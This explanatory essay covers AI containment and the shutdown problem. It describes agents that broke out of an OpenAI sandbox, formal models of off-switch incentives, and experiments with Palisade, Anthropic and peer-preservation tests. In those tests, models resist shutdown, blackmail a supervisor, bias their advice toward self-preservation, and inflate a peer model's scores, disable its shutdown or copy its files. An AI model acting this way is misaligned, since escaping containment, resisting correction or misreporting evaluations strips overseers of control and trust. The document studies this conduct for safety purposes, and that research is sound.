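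OpenAI had a safety case for the run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run was safe enough. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the alert suggests that the second was correct. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have kept the agent offline. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

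This partly supports Pinker's view of how technology becomes safe, because OpenAI noticed a fault that had done little damage and stopped expensive work to repair it. But it had spent August strengthening the same kind of barrier, and an agent found another gap within weeks. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though its scoring had already correctly penalised this kind of behaviour. The penalty evidently did not ensure that the model would avoid it.

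### A bad sandbox, or a search for gaps

Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, attributes the July attack to a badly engineered sandbox. Yann LeCun largely agrees. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the attack more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and wants people to write about it in the dry style of an air-crash report.

The published facts strongly support this reading. OpenAI put an internet-connected service inside a sandbox that should have had no internet access, and let many agents share one login for it. It left its best monitors off and resumed testing three days after a crash whose causes it only partly understood. Security engineers have long known how to avoid each of these mistakes. McGraw's diagnosis also fits the Anthropic incidents well, since the agents there found an open connection and didn't have to defeat anything.

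Blaming the flaws in the package store doesn't explain why the agents were looking for a way out, or why AISI's agents targeted real people although their sandbox held. On the opposing view, the hazard was the agents' search for a way through, and they happened to find those flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

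The order of events at OpenAI supports these researchers. A day after testing resumed, agents got back on the internet by a route the repairs had not covered. The tasks that agents discussed on the message board also support them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed. If weak barriers were the whole cause, agents with solvable tasks should have been about as likely as the others to look for gaps. But the search for gaps doesn't explain why OpenAI let the June run continue, which was an ordinary management failure.

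The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Haldar writes "more than an alignment problem", which allows that alignment was part of the problem. The researchers in Axios say that security controls won't be enough alone, which allows that they are necessary. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that what happened in July was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI also writes that basic measures such as least privilege and isolation matter as much as ever, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

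They differ over what to fix first. McGraw's diagnosis implies starting with the sandbox. If the search was the hazard, developers also need agents that stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for help or stop. Some evidence suggests that an agent's setup makes a large difference. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

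A reduction of that size is less reassuring when a company runs many agents. Suppose it runs 10,000, fewer than OpenAI launched in July, and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking the system around it. The company can expect 100 attacks. If each attack becomes 100 times less likely, the expected number falls to one, but the chance of at least one is still 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. In July, one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others, so a single attack could have been enough. Better-behaved agents make a weak sandbox less likely to fail on any one run, but a company with thousands of agents still needs a strong sandbox.

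## Whether a capable AI has reason to resist being switched off

A sandbox doesn't need to be as strong if the system inside it has no reason to resist its operators. The informal argument for expecting resistance is that an agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this argument. Depending on the assumptions about the agent's goals and beliefs, the agent either prefers to keep its off-switch or disables it.

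### The off-switch game

Utility indifference compensates an agent for a shutdown so that it has no preference about whether one happens. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, including Stuart Russell, looked instead for an agent that has an incentive to let people keep the switch. Their model has two players, a human and a robot.

The robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it has incomplete information about what she values. It can act at once without letting her intervene, for example by disabling its off-switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer to her by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

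Suppose the robot thinks the action would be worth +10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, while switching off is worth 0. Suppose also that she misjudges the action with probability *e*, so that she stops a good one or allows a bad one. If the robot acts at once, it expects

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).

If it defers, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. It therefore expects

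10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).

| Robot's confidence *p* | Human's error rate *e* | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 8 | 7 | Act |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 8 | 8.5 | Defer |

Deferring beats acting only when *e*, the human's error rate, is less than 1 − *p*, the chance that the action is bad. The robot therefore defers only if it thinks she would make fewer mistakes than it would by acting. It leaves the decision to her when it is 60 percent confident that the action is good but bypasses her at 90 percent, even though its only objective is to benefit her.

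Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, deferring to a human who never errs is at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out well or badly. A human who knows what she wants switches the robot off only to prevent a mistake. If she pressed the button at random, the robot would learn nothing from a press and would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

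*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's example of a digital assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will say yes, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the range at −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40, so Rob still asks but has very little reason to.

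Unlike a human with a fixed error rate, the human in the original model errs less often when more is at stake. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) works out when a robot defers to such a person. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the robot defers when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*). Here *σ* measures how unsure the robot is, and a larger *β* means a more erratic human. Halving *σ* cuts the limit to a quarter, so a robot that gets to know its user well may soon stop deferring to her.

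Resisting shutdown isn't always bad. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off-switch. In their model, a robot with accurate beliefs bypasses the human only when doing so is better for the human on average.

The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it estimates *p* at 0.9 when only 30 percent of such actions are good. It acts, and the human loses 4 on average, whereas she would have gained 1 if it had deferred. People want an off-switch mainly for cases in which the machine is wrong about something, but a machine that overestimates its own reliability will have little reason to leave the switch alone.

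Designers could build in more doubt, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too sure of itself has less incentive to let an irrational human stop it, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done.

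The model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Misheard answers and rival agents

Neth gives two reasons why even a robot built on this plan might not defer. The first is that it might avoid learning what the human wants, which is the reason for it to defer. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but his theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly when it learns something. Revising them correctly takes so much computation that real systems can only approximate it, and a sensible system would allow for the possibility that it might malfunction. Designers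 may also want a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such a system sometimes avoids information because the evidence might mislead it.

The other reason is that the robot may misunderstand the answer. Suppose the more confident Rob has a 2 percent chance of hearing yes as no, or no as yes. Asking is then worth about 39.7, less than the 40 Rob expects from booking without asking. If Rob asks anyway and hears no, there is a 16 percent chance that Alice said yes to a booking worth 45 on average, and an 84 percent chance that she said no to one worth −5. Booking is still worth almost 3 on average, so Rob does better by ignoring the refusal.

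Engineers can do a lot about noise. Rob could ask Alice to confirm, and a factory's emergency stop doesn't require the machine to interpret what anyone says. Neth's doubts about learning are harder to assess, because nobody knows whether future AI systems will follow any of these decision rules. Neth assumes they will, but only for the sake of argument.

Deference can also fail when there are several agents. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by an agent that can launch its campaign, scrap it, or wait for the marketing manager to decide. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other to lose money. If both campaigns run, they share a budget. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly.

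If the other campaign is not an option, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it prefers to wait. When both campaigns are possible, the first agent expects 0.39 if both wait, but 0.41 if it launches, because the manager can then no longer run only the other campaign. Once the first agent launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Neither can then gain by being the only one to switch back to waiting. The first agent now expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, although they would have expected 0.39 and 0.40 if both had left the decision to the manager.

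Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of agents will still defer if the total value of their actions is the sum of the individual values. The two campaigns don't meet this condition because they share a budget, and Agrawal and colleagues report that deference also fails under many other ways of combining values. However, the margins in their example are small, and their agents choose simultaneously without communicating.

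Communication might help agents agree to wait, or it might make them less likely to. OpenAI's agents had a message board in July, and some of them used it to join an attack they had recognised as outside their task. A developer who has found that one agent accepts being stopped should not assume that a group of agents will.

### Why any preference is enough

The robot in the off-switch game has the unusual goal of serving somebody whose wishes it doesn't fully know. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considers a much wider class of agents. His theorems concern agents that know about their off-switches and could do something about them. He contrasts these with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. People can turn MuZero off whenever they like, whatever its goals, because it doesn't know about its off-switch and couldn't do anything about it.

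In his first theorem, Thornley makes six assumptions about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Interfering with the button uses none of the agent's resources and changes only the chance of a press.

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and takes into account what it would do next.
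- It doesn't mind tampering in itself. If two histories differ only in whether the agent tampered with the button, it is indifferent between them.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- Its preferences are consistent in order, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.

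Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people will press the shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone, a 10 percent chance if the agent tries to prevent a press, and a 90 percent chance if it tries to cause one. If the agent even slightly prefers to keep running, it has a reason to try to prevent a press, because doing so raises its chance of staying on from 50 to 90 percent. Assuming nothing counts against tampering, the agent will interfere. For the same reason, an agent that prefers to shut down will try to cause a press.

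A preference between the two futures is enough, even if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility or want anything very badly. In a second theorem, Thornley argues that an agent able to tell good outcomes from bad ones well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Under his third theorem, an agent that cares enough about the future to be useful will give something up now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

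Thornley offers the theorems as a guide for designers, who can be sure an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure it violates at least one of his assumptions. One assumption is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training an aversion to tampering, although this assumption is the most tempting one to break. An agent can influence the button by disabling it, making threats or promises, or copying itself to another server. Nobody can yet inspect a trained system well enough to know that its aversion covers all of these actions and is strong enough to prevent them.

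These theorems apply only to an agent that can affect its off-switch, so they are no objection to putting the switch out of its reach. That is hard to do, though, with an agent that writes software and talks to the people who control the switch. The theorems also don't show what preferences a trained system will have.

### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar tried to work out which preferences training is likely to produce. They illustrate the difficulty with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could earn the reward by aiming for either the coin or the end. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

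Krakovna and Kramar consider every goal under which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. They assume the agent has learned one of these goals, each equally likely. They then look at a new situation, where the agent can either shut down or carry on, and prove that carrying on is the better choice under most of these goals.

In their model, a goal is a list of rewards, one for each state the agent can be in. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 9 for the shutdown state and 2 for some other state. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once but can return to the other state repeatedly. Later rewards count for less, so suppose all those visits together are worth three immediate ones. Carrying on then earns 3 × 2 = 6, so the agent shuts down for 9. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns 2 and carrying on earns 3 × 9 = 27, so the agent carries on. Neither state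 came up in training, so the swapped goal fits the training exactly as well as the original.

For each suitable state the agent could revisit, every goal that favours shutdown has a matching goal that favours carrying on. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour carrying on. That is at least half for one state and at least 90 percent for nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list their own simplifications and call for research on how often they hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that it gives enough weight to the future, and that no state has a negative reward. An agent whose goal scored most states negatively might prefer to be shut down. They also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training, which is a drastic break with its experience. The proof depends mostly on this assumption and the assumption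 that goals are equally likely.

### Thorstad's critique

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics of these proofs but denies that they support the conclusion people want to draw from them. In debates about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent), people usually raise the shutdown problem to answer the objection that humans could simply turn off a dangerous AI. They reply that it is hard to build a useful agent that would let humans do so.

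Thorstad argues that this answer works only if carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, people ask the agent to stop, and the agent refuses or tries to prevent the request. An agent that finishes its sums after a shutdown notice has resisted shutdown, but it wouldn't necessarily carry on after people told it that it was about to kill everyone. Thorstad thinks the laboratory evidence so far doesn't show that agents would resist in that situation.

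Thorstad finds the same gap in the argument from instrumental convergence. An agent may have many goals, and staying in operation may serve one of them while damaging the rest. A robot that wants to deliver coffee but also gives some weight to its customers' lives has little reason to keep running if this would kill them all. Most catastrophes would frustrate many goals. To conclude that an agent would resist shutdown even then, one has to assume that it gives human welfare and wishes no weight, or too little to outweigh its other goals. Thorstad asks for an argument for that assumption.

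#### What a request tells the agent

Thornley's first theorem is about an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad thinks this omission matters because an agent's preferences before a request can be a poor guide to what it will do afterwards. For example, his dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but prefers to drop them when he tells it to.

A request to shut down changes what the agent believes. Suppose an agent expects to do 100 units of good by carrying on, but would do 10,000 units of harm if its work led to a catastrophe, and shutting down is worth 0. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, carrying on is worth about 90. An urgent request from people who seem well informed might raise that estimate to 5 percent. Carrying on is then worth 95 − 500 = −405, so the agent has good reason to shut down. It can do this while satisfying Thornley's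 assumption about tampering, because it objects only to the likely consequences. The off-switch game relies on similar reasoning.

A request can also change what the agent cares about. An agent that respects people's wishes may be indifferent to tampering until someone asks it to stop, after which tampering would be disobedience. Thornley's assumption does not hold for such an agent.

Thorstad grants that it may be difficult to build an agent that always does what people want. But he thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning and causes a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but would not seriously harm him.

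#### Are all goals equally likely?

Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He gives the example of finding somebody's pet albino snake when nobody is watching. Most people would leave it alone, though they have never been in that situation, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, a goal that favours stealing the snake would be as likely as one that favours leaving it alone, and each additional thing a person could do with the snake would make leaving it alone even less likely.

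Today's AI models don't seem to learn like that. They pick up general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, though not perfectly. A model that would refuse to steal a garden snake would probably refuse to steal an albino one. Thorstad argues that a model can likewise learn from other situations to honour a request to shut down, especially an urgent one backed by good reasons. He does accept the milder worry that current training may include too few shutdown requests and too little about catastrophic risks, and he thinks more of both would improve safety.

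### What a defender of the theorems can say

Thorstad is right that neither theorem shows that an AI system would resist shutdown on the brink of catastrophe. The theorems aren't about catastrophe, and Krakovna and Kramar don't claim that the situations they describe are common. But Thorstad's reassurance is weaker than it first appears, for several reasons.

A request to shut down discourages resistance only in an agent that cares about what the request tells it. An agent that wants only coins learns from the request that somebody is likely to press the button soon, which gives it more reason to interfere. Thorstad notes this effect and says that defenders of the claim that AI will resist must argue that agents will be largely unconcerned with people. They can begin by pointing out that an agent that cares about people would rarely be about to cause a catastrophe, except by mistake. As Thorstad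 says, an agent that has made a mistake may well listen. But agents that don't care about people will be overrepresented among those that come close to causing a catastrophe, even if they are rare overall.

The agent also has to trust the judgement of the people asking it to switch off. In the off-switch game, a robot that is 90 percent confident it is right overrides a human who is wrong 20 percent of the time. An agent more capable than its operators will often be right when they disagree, so it may reasonably treat their alarm as weak evidence. Part of Thorstad's answer is to let people express how strongly they feel, but the agent may know that frightened people can be emphatic and still be mistaken.

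Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion can hold even if the goals are not quite equally likely. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown has exactly *n* partner goals that favour carrying on, and training makes it *k* times as likely as each of them. The chance that the agent carries on is then *n*/(*n* + *k*). With nine partners, that chance is 90 percent if *k* is 1, about 47 percent if *k* is 10, and about 8 percent if *k* is 100. Good training could therefore reverse the result, as Thorstad expects, but nobody has measured *k*, which would presumably depend on how often training included requests to stop.

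Thorstad's focus on existential catastrophe is also too narrow for assessing ordinary safety engineering. A hospital needs to be able to stop an agent that is corrupting its records, even though this doesn't threaten human extinction. Thorstad's agent complies because it finds the request credible, but an emergency stop has to work even when the operator has only a bad feeling and no time to explain it. An agent that stops when it sees good reason to is safer than one that never stops, but whether it stops still depends partly on its own judgment.

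### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Thornley's first theorem applies to an agent that prefers staying on to shutting down, or the reverse. One way to avoid this is to build an agent that has no preference between the two but still does its work well. Ordinary indifference is too fragile for this, because a small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. If an agent is indifferent between a short run in which it collects 3 coins and a long one in which it collects 10, adding one coin to the short run will make it prefer the short run.

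The agent needs what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is slightly improved. Someone who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music probably still couldn't rank them if the music job paid slightly more.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, try to train agents with gaps of this kind. The agents should have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run. An agent should prefer more coins to fewer in runs of the same length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one.

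The table shows why such an agent might leave its off-switch alone. Suppose tampering with its shutdown button costs the agent one coin.

| Action | Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Chance of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 10 | 50% |
| Tamper with it | 2 | 9 | 99% |

An agent that wants as many coins as possible tampers with the button, because it expects about 8.9 coins if it tampers and 6.5 if it doesn't. An agent of the new kind compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. Tampering loses it a coin in each comparison, and it doesn't count the better chance of a long run as a reason to tamper, so it leaves the button alone.

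#### Training and results

The training method uses a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which reduces the agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified example, suppose a perfect run earns 1 and each repetition of a length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Four short runs earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4. Two short runs and two long ones earn 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. An agent that doesn't know which lengths it chose before can do well by choosing at random each time, as long as it collects coins efficiently at whichever length it picks.

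Cullen and colleagues measure the randomness with a score called neutrality,

−Σ Pr(*l*) log<sub>2</sub> Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the chance of a run of length *l* and the sum covers all the available lengths. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1. One that chooses the same length 90 percent of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. A second score, usefulness, is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

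They tested the method in gridworlds, simple computer games in which an agent moves between squares, picks up coins, and can step on a button that makes the game last longer. Thorstad reports that the trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

This shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choices in a small game, but not yet that the agents would accept a shutdown. If a perfectly neutral agent can choose between a shorter and a longer game and collect all the coins available in either, it presses the button that delays shutdown half the time. The case for its safety depends on interference leaving the agent worse off in some way, as in the table. Developers would have to make sure that it does, which is a familiar job for safety engineers.

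#### The price of neutrality

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. He reasons that the authorities will either jail him or not, and that in both cases he will be better off if he has kept the money. He forgets that paying makes jail less likely. The neutral agent likewise does its best for each possible length of run but ignores its own power to make the run longer.

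In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button to collect more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the short run yields 1 coin and the long one 2, the ordinary agent collects 2 coins and the neutral one 1.5 on average. If the long run yields 100 coins instead, they collect 100 and 50.5. Both agents get a perfect usefulness score because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their score differs from everyday usefulness.

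Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax, the performance that developers give up for safety. The absolute loss has no upper limit, since the long run can contain any number of coins. With two possible run lengths, a neutral agent still collects at least half of what an ordinary one would, but with more lengths the share can be less than half.

The same neutrality could be a nuisance in a real machine. A delivery robot that had no preference about how long it ran would have no reason to detour to its charger. Its makers could fix this fault with an automatic recall when the battery runs low, but they would find it harder to build a fix for every case in which an agent should keep itself running, such as a long research project that depends on somebody renewing a computer account.

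Cullen and colleagues also used DReST outside gridworlds, to fine-tune language models, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the training generalised in both the game-playing agents and the language models. If that holds up, neutrality is possible in more than toy programs. But choosing evenly between short and long runs is much simpler than leaving an off-switch alone during weeks of work with access to a company's computers.

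Whether the method is worth the lost usefulness depends, as Thorstad says, on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown without it. Thornley points out that if developers have to choose between agents that people can shut down and useful agents, some will choose the useful ones. Only developers who already take the danger seriously will adopt a method that makes an agent leave work unfinished half the time, unless a regulator requires it or someone finds a version that sacrifices less usefulness.

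## What experiments on shutdown have found

Since 2025, several groups have given AI models a task, announced a shutdown and recorded how often the models resisted. Some models interfered with the shutdown in about nine runs out of ten, and others never did. In one experiment, adding an instruction moved the same model from one of these extremes to the other.

Researchers disagree about why models sometimes resist shutdown. A model may misjudge which of its instructions matters more, or it may keep working because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks. It may be imitating threatened machines from stories in its training data. Or it may value staying in operation. The cause matters because a clearer instruction would correct a misunderstanding, whereas a model that valued its own operation might follow the instruction only while it had little to lose by doing so.

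### A shutdown halfway through a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiment. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The team counted a run as shutdown resistance if the model still answered later problems.

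Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task left the rate at 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally anything else.

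Thorstad doesn't find the first result surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He gives four reasons not to conclude that future systems would resist shutdown on the brink of a catastrophe. The models weren't doing anything harmful. The study covers one kind of task. The resistance came largely from Grok 4, which other researchers already consider unusually risky. And a later experiment removed the resistance by making the instructions even clearer.

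The first two reasons are plainly right. The third is fair only for runs in which the instructions mentioned shutdown beforehand. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted shutdown about nine times in ten. Those runs matter too, because engineers expect an emergency stop to work whatever the operator said when starting the machine.

### Whether clearer instructions are enough

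Thorstad's fourth reason is based on an experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at what they do. The team built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the team told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| To solve the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
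| That a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
| That shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent failure rate looks worse than it is because Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate shutdown as a failure, including runs in which the model tried to save its results or hand in its answers early. Schlatter and colleagues counted only runs in which the model succeeded in evading shutdown, so their rates aren't comparable with Google DeepMind's.

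The model's written reasoning supports the view that it was unsure what people wanted. Whenever it was warned of a possible shutdown and didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89 percent of those runs, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The instructions that produced full compliance also corrected a more basic misunderstanding. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing any commands because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so the team told it to keep using the command.

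In over 500 runs, the same wording stopped all attempts by o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, to avoid shutdown. A participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, then repeated the comparison on o4-mini in Palisade's test environment. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with an instruction from Palisade to allow it, and in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. The project tested only one model, and 100 runs without resistance are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

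Palisade had found a rate of 23.4 percent in 1,000 runs for the first of those conditions. Both teams had put the instruction in the system prompt, which contains the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. According to BlueDot's account, Palisade saw more resistance with the instruction there than in the user's message. A company would naturally put a permanent safety rule in the system prompt, so it can't assume that a sentence that works in a user's message will also work there.

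Google DeepMind concludes that these tests show a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and give little evidence that models pursue an agenda of their own. It doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. It also accepts that the results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, which this kind of test is too noisy to measure.

Palisade's researchers agree that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the behaviour, and say they never claimed to have found a survival drive. But every model they tested resisted shutdown more when warned that the machine held its only copy and that the model would never run again. In Google DeepMind's test, threatening the model with replacement made no difference, but its instructions also set a clear order of priorities. If these models have any preference for survival, clear instructions outweighed it on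 this task.

In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, a critic argues that ambiguity is the wrong explanation. The critic thinks the model reasons that a shutdown would keep it from its goal and acts on that, but for now gives even more weight to explicit instructions. One of the investigators replies that this reasoning is about a single task somebody had just given the model, which is different from a general tendency to preserve itself that it might have acquired in training. The critic answers that instrumental convergence has only ever meant that kind of reasoning, repeated over many tasks.

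They agree on most of what happened. The model treated the off-switch as an obstacle, as Omohundro predicted, and a sentence in its instructions was enough to stop this behavior. They disagree about how much developers can rely on such instructions. An instruction to allow shutdown covers only shutdown, but an agent on a long job will meet many other obstacles, such as a spending limit or a slow reviewer, and nobody can list them all in advance. The critic also expects the underlying reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, which these experiments don't test.

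### Blackmail at an imaginary company

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models would do something harmful to avoid replacement. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the 2025 study put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies. Each model worked as an email agent with a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, and could read the company's email archive, send messages and issue commands.

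In the best-known version, Claude 4 learned from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The incident attracted attention when Anthropic described it in Claude 4's system card, the report a developer publishes on the testing of a new model. Yet in Palisade's first published tests the same year, the two Claude 4 models never resisted shutdown, with or without an instruction to allow it. How a model acts in one kind of test can therefore be a very poor guide to how it will act in another.

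Critics object that the scenario was contrived. The emails supplied both a threat and a way to respond to it, and Lawfare notes that the misconduct was common at least when the models had reason to think ethical alternatives would fail. A separate Google DeepMind study, published in March 2026, supports a version of this objection. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the study found that blackmail and similar behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. The risk fell to almost nothing without that language, which businesses almost never use in their own prompts.

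The essay *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* suggests that conflicting instructions may explain the blackmail too. It also reports a result that doesn't fit this explanation well. When Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to the prompts, the blackmail continued, and Anthropic concluded that instructions don't reliably prevent bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues also found that models misbehaved more when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. The opposite would be expected if the models were only playing along with an obvious story, although models may not report their beliefs accurately.

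The contrived setups are a good reason not to treat any rate from these tests as a forecast, but a weaker reason to ignore the results. Carmakers use crash tests, which are also contrived, to learn what happens in a collision, not how often drivers have one. The Anthropic test shows that a model with a goal, private information and an email account could turn to blackmail. A company might want to know about that risk before giving an agent all three.

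### A model in two roles

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with no off-switch, in which a model advises whether to replace an AI system with a better one. For example, the system in use might average 80 percent on a set of standard tests and the proposed replacement 82 percent. The model answers once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the replacement, with the same figures both times.

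Keeping the old system or replacing it could each be sensible, since a small improvement may not justify the trouble of switching, but a model's advice shouldn't depend on which system it is speaking as. Migliarini and colleagues counted a case as self-preservation when the model advised keeping the old system when speaking as that system, but advised replacing it when speaking as the candidate replacement. They tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios each, and 13 of them reversed their advice this way more than 40 percent of the time. The rate was 61 percent for GPT-5.2, 78 percent for a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before it answers, and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

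The models justified keeping the old system by inventing drawbacks of switching, then dismissed the same drawbacks when they spoke as the candidate. The bias was worst when the two systems were closely matched, which made either choice easy to defend. More reasoning reduced the bias. The ordinary version of one Qwen model reversed itself in 77 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for a version trained to reason first. Describing the new system as a continuation of the old one also reduced the bias, while presenting the two as competitors increased it.

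"Self-preservation" is a strong term for this behavior, because a candidate that argues for its own installation has nothing to preserve yet. A lawyer who argued first for one client and then for the other would show the same pattern, so the test is better evidence for role-play than for a wish to survive. The role still affects the advice, even when keeping the old system would be a security risk. A company can deal with this by applying the rule it already has for people, that nobody should judge a case in which they have an interest.

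### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which Yujin Potter and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested whether models protect other models from shutdown. Models that resisted shutdown only to finish their work would have no reason to do this. In the paper's scenarios, a model evaluates another AI agent or manages the server that holds the other agent's files, and doing the job honestly will lead to that agent's shutdown or deletion. Nobody tells the model to prevent this. It is told only how well the two have worked together in the past.

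All eight models in the study protected the other agent in some runs. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its files to safety, or behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the other agent had been a good partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task as unethical. Protection was weaker but still present when the other agent had been uncooperative.

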